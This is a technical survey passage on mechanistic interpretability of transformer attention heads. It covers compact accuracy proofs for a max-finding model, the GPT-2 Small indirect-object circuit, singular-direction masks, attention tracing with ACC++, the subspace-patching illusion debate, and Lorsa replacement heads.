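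To see how much the heads added, they measured how often a predictor ranked a randomly chosen model that follows nesting above one that doesn't. Guessing would score 50%. Predictions based on the presence of such a head scored 85% on models held out at random, but predictions based only on the training settings (depth, width and a penalty on large weights) scored 95%. When the held-out models had a combination of depth and penalty absent from the fitting data, predictions from the settings dropped to 54%, while those from the heads still scored 73%. Checking for these heads was therefore most useful when the fitting data contained no similar models.

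They also replaced every head's attention with equal attention to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by 0.6% on average, so whole-model retention was about 99%. The same change had large effects on the new strings, and its effects on the two kinds of data were weakly correlated (0.24). So a head that seems unnecessary on familiar inputs may matter a great deal on others.

In some models, flattening the attention even improved accuracy on the new strings. These models had heads that attended to the offending positions only when the string also ended with too many closing brackets. Such heads were more common in models that follow the nesting rule, yet they seemed to interfere with it. Li and colleagues conclude that an attention pattern can predict that a model will follow a rule without implementing the rule itself. That conclusion depends on how they classified the heads.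 The improvement appeared when they used attention on the new strings, but when they used attention on familiar strings, flattening tended to lower accuracy for every type of head.

A second experiment used 79 models that turn English statements into questions. From "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that uses the sentence's structure should produce "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that moves the first auxiliary verb would begin with "Doesn't". How strongly a model attended to the main verb's auxiliary on familiar sentences again helped to predict which rule it followed, with a ranking score of 76%. Removing that attention pattern barely changed the models' behaviour.

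Both experiments had two candidate rules known in advance and many models to compare, which researchers rarely have for a head in a large language model. For single models, Li and colleagues point to two studies that used causal evidence. Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) found that features with a causal role on familiar data predicted errors on new data better than features without one. Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2026) inspected attention patterns in a counting task, predicted a specific way the model would fail, and confirmed the prediction by constructing a visual illusion for the model.

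## A model that finds the largest number and a proof of how much its account retains

Testing on new inputs, which exposed the bracket-matching substitutes, can only find failures on the inputs researchers try. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) chose a task small enough for them to cover every input. They used an account of an attention head to prove that a model answers at least a certain share of all possible inputs correctly.

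The model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. The model has one layer with one attention head and no MLP, and its residual stream has 32 dimensions. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the possible sequences. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy over all sequences.

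According to the account, the head attends more to larger numbers, whatever number comes last, and copies what it attends to. The attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of one in the number, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it.

The weights support this. Gross and colleagues computed a table of raw scores for every pair of final number and attended number, and took its singular value decomposition. The largest singular value averaged about 7,800 and the next 13, so a single direction holds more than 99.99% of the table's squared norm. Its query side is nearly constant across final numbers, and its key side rises steadily with the attended number. In the OV circuit, every number from about 7 upwards raises its own logit most. The exceptions hardly matter because all four numbers are below 7 in only about 0.01% of sequences.

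The account leaves out position and the direct path, through which the final number affects the output without passing through the head. Both have small effects. When Gross and colleagues set the part of the attention scores that depends on position to zero, average accuracy was 99.93%, no worse than before.

### From an account to a guaranteed accuracy

The ablations in earlier cases replaced the unexplained part of a head with zero, an average or a value from another text. Gross and colleagues instead replace that part with the value that would harm the model's performance most, which they call a pessimal ablation. If the ablated model still gives the right answer, the real model must give it too.

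For the QK circuit, they split the table of scores $S$ into a low-rank part $L$, which they compute exactly, and a remainder. Suppose that the final number is $q$, the largest is $m$ and a smaller one is $t$. Then

$$S_{qm} - S_{qt} \ge L_{qm} - L_{qt} - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a limit that no difference between two entries in one row of the remainder can exceed.

A simplified model that reads only two numbers shows how this leads to a bound on accuracy. The margins below are round figures close to typical values in the main model that Gross and colleagues studied, and the example ignores position and the direct path:

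- The low-rank part gives the larger number a score advantage of 1.2 for each unit of the gap $g$ between the two numbers.
- Full attention to the larger number puts its logit at least 7 above that of any wrong answer.
- Full attention to the smaller number puts a wrong answer's logit at most 43 above that of the right one.

If the head gives a share $a$ of its attention to the larger number, the right answer is certain to win when $7a > 43(1-a)$. The ratio $a/(1-a)$ is at least $e^{1.2g-\varepsilon}$, so the condition becomes

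$$1.2g - \varepsilon > \ln\frac{43}{7} \approx 1.82.$$

For the numbers 30 and 28, which have a gap of 2, the larger number's advantage without any remainder is 2.4, and it gets 92% of the attention. The right answer gains 6.4 and the worst rival at most 3.6. If the remainder could reduce the advantage by 1, the larger number might get only 80% of the attention. The right answer would then gain 5.6 and the rival up to 8.5, so the pair counts as an error, although the real model may well answer it correctly.

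The last step is to count how many of the 4,096 ordered pairs pass. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the condition holds for every gap of 3 or more, which covers 3,782 pairs. In another 64 pairs the two numbers are equal, so the head can only copy the right answer. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore 3,846 out of 4,096, or 93.9%.

For sequences of four numbers, Gross and colleagues use a property of softmax to avoid checking every sequence. If the model is right on all the sequences that contain only the largest number, the final number and copies of one other number from the original sequence, it is also right on the original. They therefore check only combinations of three numbers, at most 64³ (262,144) of them, and call this the cubic proof. The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking all these combinations by treating all the numbers that are far enough below the largest as a single worst case. The required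 gap is usually between 1 and 5, and the sequences that fall short of it, about 6.9% of the total, count as errors.

### How small remainders add up

The value of $\varepsilon$ depends on how much calculation the researchers allow. The table of scores is a product of four matrices: the embeddings of the final number, $W_Q$, the transpose of $W_K$ and the embeddings of the attended number. Multiplying them out gives the exact remainder, but a shorter proof has to avoid that multiplication. Gross and colleagues therefore removed the one or two largest directions from each matrix and looked for a quick way to bound the product of what was left.

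The table below gives their limits for the main model, divided by $\sqrt{32}$ to put them on the same scale as the attention scores. The last two columns apply each limit to the two-number example.

| How to limit the remainder | $\varepsilon$ | Gap needed | Pairs guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four leftovers | 0.33 | 2 | 96.9% |
| Limit the differences within rows, multiplying out only some of the matrices | 1.0 | 3 | 93.9% |
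| Use the largest singular value of the product | 1.9 | 4 | 90.9% |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four leftovers | 7.6 | 8 | 79.5% |
| Limit the differences within rows, one matrix at a time | 17 | 16 | 59.0% |
| Multiply the norms of the four leftovers | 483 | None is enough | 1.6% |

Every row uses the same model and account. The true effect of the remainder is about a quarter of the difference in score between neighbouring numbers. The crudest limit on this effect is about 1,500 times larger and exceeds the difference in score between 0 and 63.

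Multiplying separate limits is safe but pessimistic, because it assumes the errors of each matrix line up with those of the next. Suppose one matrix stretches the first axis by 4 and shrinks the second to a quarter, and the next does the opposite. Together they leave every vector unchanged, but multiplying their largest singular values gives a limit of 16. A researcher who doesn't know how the matrices fit together has to allow for 16. Every further matrix or layer multiplies the limit again.

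Gross and colleagues call such leftovers structureless and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they do not build up. Their own check suggests that the leftovers here have a little structure. When they replaced the entries with random ones from the same distribution, the largest difference within a row averaged 1.31 before rescaling, compared with 1.85 in the model. The real errors were larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest that this pattern survives training because a large maximum tends to exceed the next-largest number by more.

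Taking worst cases separately also loosens a bound when quantities are added. Suppose two contributions to a logit are +5 and −5 for one final number, but −5 and +5 for another. Their sum is zero in both cases, but adding the worst case of each gives −10. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by averaging out the variation that matters least and combining the average with the other contribution before they take the worst case. This step raised the average accuracy guaranteed by the sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same amount of calculation.

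### Proof length against tightness

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: running the model on every sequence, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute its bound. The table gives the main results, averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
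| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank QK | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank QK and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |
| As above, but with cheaper limits on both remainders | 2 million | 28.3% |

Dividing these figures by the true accuracy gives a guaranteed form of whole-model retention, which is about 95% for the cubic proof. This measure is informative here, unlike in most earlier cases, because guessing would score only 1.6%.

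The cubic proof offers by far the best trade-off, losing less than five percentage points while needing about four million times less computation. The low-rank steps look poor by comparison, since at this size they save no operations over the plain sub-cubic proof. Their advantage is that the computation needed to check the QK circuit and the direct path grows more slowly as the model gets larger. No variant could avoid multiplying out the OV circuit. Gross and colleagues attribute this partly to a gap in their account, in which they state that the head copies but not how its matrices produce the copying.

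Proofs that use more of the account give weaker bounds overall, because they also compress the model more. Among proofs of the same type, a more accurate account gives tighter bounds: they were tighter for models whose QK table was closer to rank one. In the clearest case, closeness to rank one explained 41% of the variation in tightness between models.

The strategies also worked on 604 other models that read 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, the cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% on average in under two minutes. Testing a model on every sequence would have taken about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

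### A bound over all inputs and an average over a sample

Sampling is the better way to estimate average accuracy. Running one of these models on 10,000 random sequences would typically give its accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points, while the cubic proof's bound is nearly five points too low. But a sample provides little information about rare inputs or inputs drawn differently. The proof identifies whole classes of sequences on which the model makes no errors, so Gross and colleagues can reweight the classes to get a bound for any other mix of valid sequences, including one chosen by an adversary. The bound may be weak if the new mix gives more weight to classes that the proof did not identify as error-free.

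The evidence for the account is that it makes a much shorter proof possible while keeping most of the bound. A high bound alone does not confirm the account, because running the model on every sequence gives the best bound without any account. A low bound may come from a wrong account or from a crude limit on the remainder. The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round, and Gross and colleagues left it to later work to prove that rounding is harmless.

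Language models make this kind of proof much harder. No rule specifies the right next word of a web page as exactly as "the largest number" specifies the right answer in this task. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 127 trillion combinations of three tokens, so even a cubic proof would require a great deal of computation. Real models also have many layers, with MLPs and layer normalisation between the heads, and the limits on the remainders would grow at each step. Above all, researchers would need accurate accounts of most of the model. The copy-suppression account leaves nearly a quarter of one head's effect unexplained by its own measure, and assuming the worst case for that quarter could weaken the guarantee far more than its average effect suggests. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether the method can scale, and suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the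 typical case.

### Later formal guarantees

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to an MLP layer in small transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. In their account, each neuron computes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and the sum of these areas approximates an integral whose value is known. They proved a limit on the error of this approximation without running the layer on every pair of numbers. The heads in these models always split their attention equally between the two numbers, so the proof did not need an account of where the heads attend.

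*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs to compare two accounts of 100 networks without attention, trained on the ways of rearranging five objects. One account never gave an accuracy bound above zero, while the other guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. Many of the networks with a 0% bound departed from the second account in ways the researchers could identify. Averaging the bounds over all 100 networks would have hidden these departures.

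Work since 2025 has developed the idea in two directions. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations of a model. The tightness of the bound measures an explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof measures its simplicity. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies software for verifying neural networks to circuit discovery, the automated search for the parts of a network that produce a behaviour. This can guarantee that a circuit agrees with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. It can also guarantee agreement when the rest of the network is replaced with any values in a continuous range, rather than with a single choice such as an average. In experiments on vision models, the circuits had much stronger guarantees than those found by standard methods.

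## Indirect-object heads in GPT-2 Small and the directions inside them

Gross and colleagues could account for their whole model because it had only one head. For GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues tried to account for every head that matters to one task, indirect object identification. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Later researchers looked for the directions inside these heads that perform the task, which led to a dispute about whether the model actually uses every direction that can change its behaviour.

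### Twenty-six heads and three tests

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's output along one route with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" falls, the route matters.

Three heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, had a large positive direct effect on the output. Wang and colleagues call them name movers. At the final token, their attention to the correct name averages 0.59. To check whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed vectors for many names through each head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix. The input name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

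Four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John), make the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They attend from the final token to the second "John" and write information that steers the name movers' queries away from that name. Some of this information identifies the repeated name, but the information about where the name first occurred has a larger effect. Earlier heads that detect repetition supply this position. The full circuit has 26 heads, including backup heads and negative heads such as L10H7, which lower the correct name's logit.

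Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when the heads in the circuit $C$ run normally and the outputs of all other heads are replaced with averages. The first test, faithfulness, compares $F(C)$ with $F(M)$, where $M$ is the whole model and $F(M)$ is 3.56. They differ by 0.46, so the circuit retains 87% of the model's performance. If every head's output were replaced with an average, the final token would receive no information about which names the sentence contains, and the logit difference should be close to zero. The 87% is therefore more informative than whole-model retention for a single head. But it depends on the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left intact. The model cannot do the task with all the MLPs after the first layer removed.

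Faithfulness can't detect a missing duplicate. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which can do the task. An account that lists only one of them would pass. The completeness test exposes the omission by removing the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model, then measuring

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

If $K$ is the sub-circuit that the account lists, removing it leaves nothing of the circuit, but the model still works, so the gap is large. There are too many possible sets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built by a greedy search for the largest gap. The gap was small for the random sets and the classes, but the search found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's full logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test. The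 sets on which it fails mix heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of them.

Minimality tests whether the circuit contains any unnecessary heads. A head passes if removing it changes the logit difference after some set of other heads has been removed from the circuit. Every head passed, but for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

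A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit. A researcher judging by faithfulness alone would therefore have preferred it, although it was the worse account. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads from it quickly showed that it was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also used their account to predict a failure. If the model identifies the answer as the name that occurs only once, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause more errors. With such a sentence, GPT-2 Small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence that repeated "John" lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

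### A trained mask over singular directions

*Beyond Components* (2025), whose trained masks appeared earlier as one way to choose directions, looks for a smaller unit than the head. Each singular direction of every QK, OV and MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small has a mask value $m_r$ between 0 and 1. Outside the QK matrices, a masked direction receives its input from a corrupted prompt, a slightly altered sentence with a different right answer. If $x$ is the input on the real prompt and $x'$ the input on the corrupted one, the matrix's output becomes

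$$\sum_r \sigma_r \left[ m_r\,(x \cdot u_r) + (1-m_r)\,(x' \cdot u_r) \right] v_r.$$

A mask value of 1 keeps the real information along the direction, and a value of 0 replaces all of it. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the masks to minimise

$$D(p \,\|\, p_m) + \lambda \sum_r m_r,$$

where $p$ is the intact model's distribution over next tokens, $p_m$ is the masked model's, and the sum covers every direction in every matrix. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.00015. Keeping one more direction is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the KL divergence by more than 0.00015. They trained the masks on 1,000 sentences and tested them on another 1,000.

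They also applied the method to two other tasks. In one, the model has to complete a question such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with the right pronoun. In the other, it has to complete a phrase such as "from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Exact match | Accuracy with the mask | Accuracy when intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
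| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 77% | 70% | 79% |
| Gendered pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 86% | 75% | 77% |
| Later year | 4.8% | 0.23 | 33% | Not reported | Not reported |

The intact model's accuracy of 79% is lower than the 99.3% of cases in which Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small prefers the right name. They compared only the two names, whereas accuracy here presumably requires the right name to score higher than every other token. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a similar accuracy of 79.7%.

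On the indirect-object task, the mask retains 70/79, or 89%, of the model's accuracy. It changes more answers than the fall in accuracy suggests, based on the exact-match score, which is apparently the share of prompts on which the masked and intact models give the same answer. Calculating head-effect retention would also require the KL divergence with every direction masked, which the paper does not report. The 33% exact match on the year task fits poorly with the paper's claim that pruning had minimal impact there, although many different years are correct, so a changed answer can still be right.

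GPT-2 Small has about 37,000 of these directions, so the surviving 8.7% amounts to about 3,200. The paper describes the masks as keeping only a handful per layer, but this is roughly 270 per layer. The result shows that the model can do most of the task with a small share of its directions, but 3,200 is far too many for a researcher to interpret one by one.

A rank-matched control would show whether the particular directions matter. *Beyond Components* states that random singular directions and the directions with the largest singular values both gave much higher KL divergence than the trained selection, but it reports no numbers for either comparison and does not say whether the number of directions was the same. Random directions would also be a weak control, because training selected the surviving directions to keep KL divergence low.

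### Several functions in one name mover

The broader claim of *Beyond Components* is that one head can hold several independent functions. Its main example is the name mover L9H6, for which it interprets three directions of the QK matrix:

- Direction 1, with a mask value of 0.53, gives the first token of the text a score 20 to 25 times as high as that of later tokens.
- Direction 7, with a mask value of 0.64, separates names from actions. Names score 3.5 on average, while words such as "went" and "gave" score −4.4.
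- Direction 28, with a mask value of 0.97, favours names, especially on their first mention. For example, "Kevin" scores 5.2 on first mention and 2.1 on the second.

This description is more detailed than "attends to names and copies them", but it covers only where the head attends. The evidence for the labels is uneven. Direction 28 gives the word "and" a score of 2.9 to 3.9, higher than the second mention of "Kevin", so it responds to more than names. The paper suggests that one direction in another name mover, L10H0, is biased towards the right name because it gives that name the higher score in 54–59% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

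The labels also come from inspecting scores, not from removing one direction at a time and seeing which function fails. A singular value decomposition always produces directions at right angles, whether or not the head has separate functions. Three directions with different scores could be parts of a single computation that needs all three. The paper acknowledges that it does not establish each direction's causal role in the model's behaviour.

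For the pronoun task, the researchers took OV directions that respond differently to masculine and feminine contexts and replaced each one's activation with its average on prompts of the opposite gender. This changed 83.5% of the model's "he" answers to "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" answers to "he", although it reduced the average logit difference on feminine prompts from 2.84 to 1.01. When they also multiplied the directions' singular values by five, every answer changed for both genders. The unamplified result is better evidence of what the directions normally do, because amplification pushes the model well outside its usual range.

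The pronoun task also shows why a large singular value is a poor guide to a direction's importance. One OV direction in L11H7 writes strongly towards "her" and "herself" and has a singular value of 22, more than twice that of any other gender direction listed in the paper. The trained mask discarded this direction, whose average activation was nearly the same in masculine contexts (0.755) as in feminine ones (0.774), so it could hardly help the model choose the right pronoun.

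### Tracing what makes a head attend

A mask identifies directions that a task needs, but it doesn't show which earlier components wrote the information a head reads along them. Attention-causal communication (ACC), which Franco and Crovella introduced in 2025, traces that information to its source. It takes a single event, such as L9H6 attending from the final token to "Mary", and looks for the earlier outputs that caused it. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces a refined version, ACC++.

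Let $o_c$ be the output of component $c$ at token $i$. Because the residual stream adds up these outputs, the attention score from token $i$ to token $j$ splits into

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_c \sum_r (o_c \cdot u_r)\, \sigma_r\, (v_r \cdot x_j).$$

Each term pairs one earlier component with one singular direction of the head's QK matrix, and Franco and colleagues treat each pair as a candidate signal. For example, one candidate might be what an S-inhibition head wrote along the fifth direction that L9H6 reads. The formula splits the query side, and they split the key side in the same way.

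ACC++ then proceeds in four steps:

1. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight.
2. Remove the candidate with the largest estimated contribution and recompute the weight.
3. Repeat until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.
4. Do the same for the heads that wrote those signals, and continue back through the model.

The measure here should be the attention weight rather than the raw score, because a signal can raise every token's score by the same large amount without changing where the head attends.

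The original ACC replaced the softmax with a linear approximation and selected components and directions separately. Franco and colleagues found that, as a result, it included many components that the head's attention didn't depend on. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, the average graph for one prompt shrank from 205 components and 639 connections under ACC to 85 components and 154 connections under ACC++. In the larger Gemma-2 2B, connections fell from 7,086 to 215. Most of the signals in the ACC++ graphs use only one singular direction.

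Two tests provide evidence that these signals are causal. In the first, ACC++ removes candidate signals until the head would no longer attend to the token. The result is therefore true by construction, and it concerns only one attention weight. A more independent test deleted some of the selected signals as the model ran and measured its performance on the task. Franco and colleagues report that this often had a measurable effect, even though the residual stream hardly changed (the cosine similarity before and after was close to 0.99), so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. Both tests remove signals, so they provide evidence that the signals are necessary, while the trained masks test whether a set of directions is sufficient.

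Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal from passages where it was strong. They then tested whether a language model acting as judge accepted the description more often for such passages than for random ones. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The researchers intended the test only to distinguish signals from noise, so a vague description can pass.

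Because ACC++ works on one prompt at a time, it can show differences that averages hide. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into distinct groups that depended largely on which name came first, and the same heads received different signals in different groups. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the S-inhibition heads mainly transmit a position. It also means a mask trained on both name orders has to keep the directions for both, even if any one sentence needs fewer. Across languages, the model reused many of the same heads, but the signals between them often differed, so circuits with the same heads can still respond to different signals.

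### How a patch can create its own pathway

Researchers often test a direction by patching it. They run the model on one prompt and set the component along that direction to its value from another prompt. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that the output can change as expected even when the model doesn't store the relevant information in that direction.

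Their simplest example is a network that outputs its input. For an input $x$, it computes three hidden values and then an output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The information travels through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ also contains the input, but it is disconnected, because the output ignores it. The value $h_2$ is dormant. It is always zero on real inputs, although the output would change if it weren't. Now run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5:

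| Patch | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The diagonal is the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two runs have components $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$ along it, so the patch adds $4/\sqrt{2}$ times $v$, which is $(2, 2, 0)$. The difference between the runs along $v$ comes entirely from $h_1$, but the patch spreads it over both $h_1$ and $h_2$. This sets $h_2$ to 2, a value that never occurs in normal use, and the output rises by 4. The diagonal therefore seems to control the output as well as $h_3$ does, even though patching all of $h_1$ and $h_2$ together doesn't change the output.

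Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the two names in the first clause, to make the model prefer the repeated name. They chose the direction with distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues that trains a direction to have the largest possible effect when patched. They applied it to the hidden layer of the layer-8 MLP and to the residual stream just after that layer, both of which lie between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers.

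A position signal in the MLP is suspect because Wang and colleagues had found that the MLP contributes little to the task. The MLP also has room for many disconnected directions. Its output matrix reduces 3,072 hidden values to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues counted a direction in the residual stream as readable if it can affect the name movers' queries. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference, where 100% would make the two names' logits equal on average.

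| What the patch replaces | In the MLP's hidden layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the unreadable part | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output eliminates most of the patch's effect. This implies that that part was supplying the difference between the prompts, as $h_1$ does in the small network. In the residual stream, the same removal makes little difference. The S-inhibition heads write along the direction found there, which is also close to the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention between the two names (cosine similarity 0.78). Makelov and colleagues therefore regard the residual-stream direction as a real part of the mechanism.

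Testing on fresh inputs doesn't catch this problem, because the trained directions had these effects on sentences with new names, objects and templates. After the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, the search still found a direction with an effect stronger than 46.7%, so the search's success cannot depend on anything the layer had learned.

The masks in *Beyond Components* avoid the simplest form of the problem. They can only scale the singular directions of a matrix, and those with singular values above zero lie entirely in the part of the input that affects the matrix's output. A mask therefore cannot combine a direction that affects the output with one that does not. But if the effects of two directions normally cancel, a mask can still keep one direction and corrupt the other, giving the kept direction an effect it does not have in the intact model.

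Comparing the result with a patch of the whole vector can reveal possible dormant pathways. Lieberum and colleagues' three-dimensional swap in Chinchilla had the same effect as the full swap, which is reassuring. Wong and colleagues, however, recovered much more of an effect in Llama with a single direction than with the whole vector. A dormant pathway could explain this, but it isn't the only possibility, since the trained direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream also outperformed the whole vector.

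### The reply and what remains in dispute

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the small network can also be described using both the diagonal $(1, 1, 0)$ and the opposite diagonal $(1, -1, 0)$. For an input of 1, the first diagonal contributes +1 to the output, the opposite one contributes −1, and $h_3$ contributes +1. On this description, the network has three active routes and nothing is dormant. The two diagonal routes always cancel, and the patch changes only one of them.

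Both descriptions give the correct output for every input, so we can't choose between them by observing the network's normal behaviour. For GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues prefer the view that the MLP takes no meaningful part in the task. The random-weights result supports this view. Another reason is that they expect any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream to contain a direction like the one they found, and it would be surprising if every such layer took part. They found similar directions when they made GPT-2 XL change its answers to factual questions, for instance placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In preferring this view, they also assume that heads and MLP layers are meaningful units, which they defend on the grounds that the two tend to do different jobs.

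Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. The proposed check could then reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves would accept. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but credit the examples with advancing the field.

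The objection to the definition is hard to dismiss, because the small network shows that whether a direction counts as dormant can depend on the choice of axes. But this objection does not make the diagonal patch good evidence that the network uses that route, since a patch can produce the same output under either description. The objection to the evidence concerns the experiments, and better training and evaluation might avoid directions like the one in the MLP. Testing on new sentences alone is less likely to rule them out, because the random-weights result shows that a direction can have a consistent effect on such sentences even when the layer has learned nothing about the task.

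Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which all information at a token has to pass through, and checking more than a direction's effect on the output. For the position signal, for example, one can check whether the S-inhibition heads write along the direction and whether the name movers read it. The two groups still disagree about whether a direction that fails these checks reveals a pathway that the patch created or a real one whose effect another pathway normally cancels.

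## Replacing attention with simpler heads or fixed patterns

Most of the substitutes so far simplify one head or a small group of heads without changing how the model is divided into heads. Researchers have also replaced many heads at once, either with new heads trained to reproduce a layer's output or with attention patterns that never change. One reason to train new heads is that an existing head may do several unrelated jobs.

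### One head with three jobs

Luger and colleagues, who also studied the answer-selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, examined an early head in the same model known for measuring line width. From a line break, this head attends to the previous line break and helps the model compute the length of the line between them. On ordinary text, the head also attends from "776" back to "1" when the tokenizer splits "1776" into those two tokens. When the tokenizer splits a long word, such as "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", the head often attends from the later part to the earlier one.

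These three behaviours covered most of the examples they looked at. The head's queries, keys and outputs also formed a separate cluster for each behaviour in a principal component analysis. Luger and colleagues use such clusters to suggest hypotheses rather than test them, because high-variance directions don't necessarily affect where the head attends.

A substitute that only measures line width could therefore retain nearly all of this head's effect on wrapped text and almost none of it on a list of dates. Its average score would depend mostly on how often each kind of text occurs in the test data. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out that removing a head with several functions disrupts all of them, so deleting this head doesn't help separate its behaviours.

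Luger and colleagues propose a more direct test. The test would be to find weights for three new heads, each isolating one behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original head's output. They leave this to future work. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published such a test for this head or any similar one.

The test would be harder than it seems because attention weights always add up to one. A head that handles only years must still attend to something in a text without years, and must write almost nothing when it does. It would also be worth leaving out one of the three heads at a time to see whether only the matching behaviour fails.

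A substitute written from a description of the head could fail too. Individual examples suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. A substitute built to handle the full range would therefore be wrong about 1990.

### Thousands of heads that each write along one direction

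He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced whole attention layers. They start from the hypothesis that a layer's real units don't line up with its heads, so that one head can contain several units and one unit can be spread over several heads. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention or Lorsa, gives each layer far more heads than it had, but lets each one write along only a single direction:

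$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(x_j \cdot w_V), \qquad h_i = z_i\, w_O.$$

Here $w_V$ and $w_O$ are vectors rather than matrices as in an ordinary head, so the OV circuit has rank one. $z_i$ measures how active the head is at token $i$. Only the heads with the largest values of $z_i$ contribute to the output at that token. Training minimises the squared difference between Lorsa's output and the original layer's.

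| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active at each token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Original parameters | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Lorsa parameters | 18 million | 512 million |

Lorsa's QK circuits are as large as the originals, and 64 Lorsa heads share each circuit in Pythia. Each group of 64 is almost the same as an ordinary head with 64 output directions, except that only a few of those directions are active at once. Lorsa therefore comes close to replacing Pythia's 12 heads with 96 heads of the same size. The layer is simpler only at each individual token, where 64 numbers describe its output instead of 768.

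He and colleagues also wanted QK circuits of rank one, but performance dropped severely when they gave the queries and keys fewer dimensions than in the original heads, or used fewer separate QK circuits than there were original heads. They suggest that some units may need many QK dimensions, as an induction head does to match many different tokens. This fits the Chinchilla result, where three dimensions were enough to choose among the labels A to D but not among random letters.

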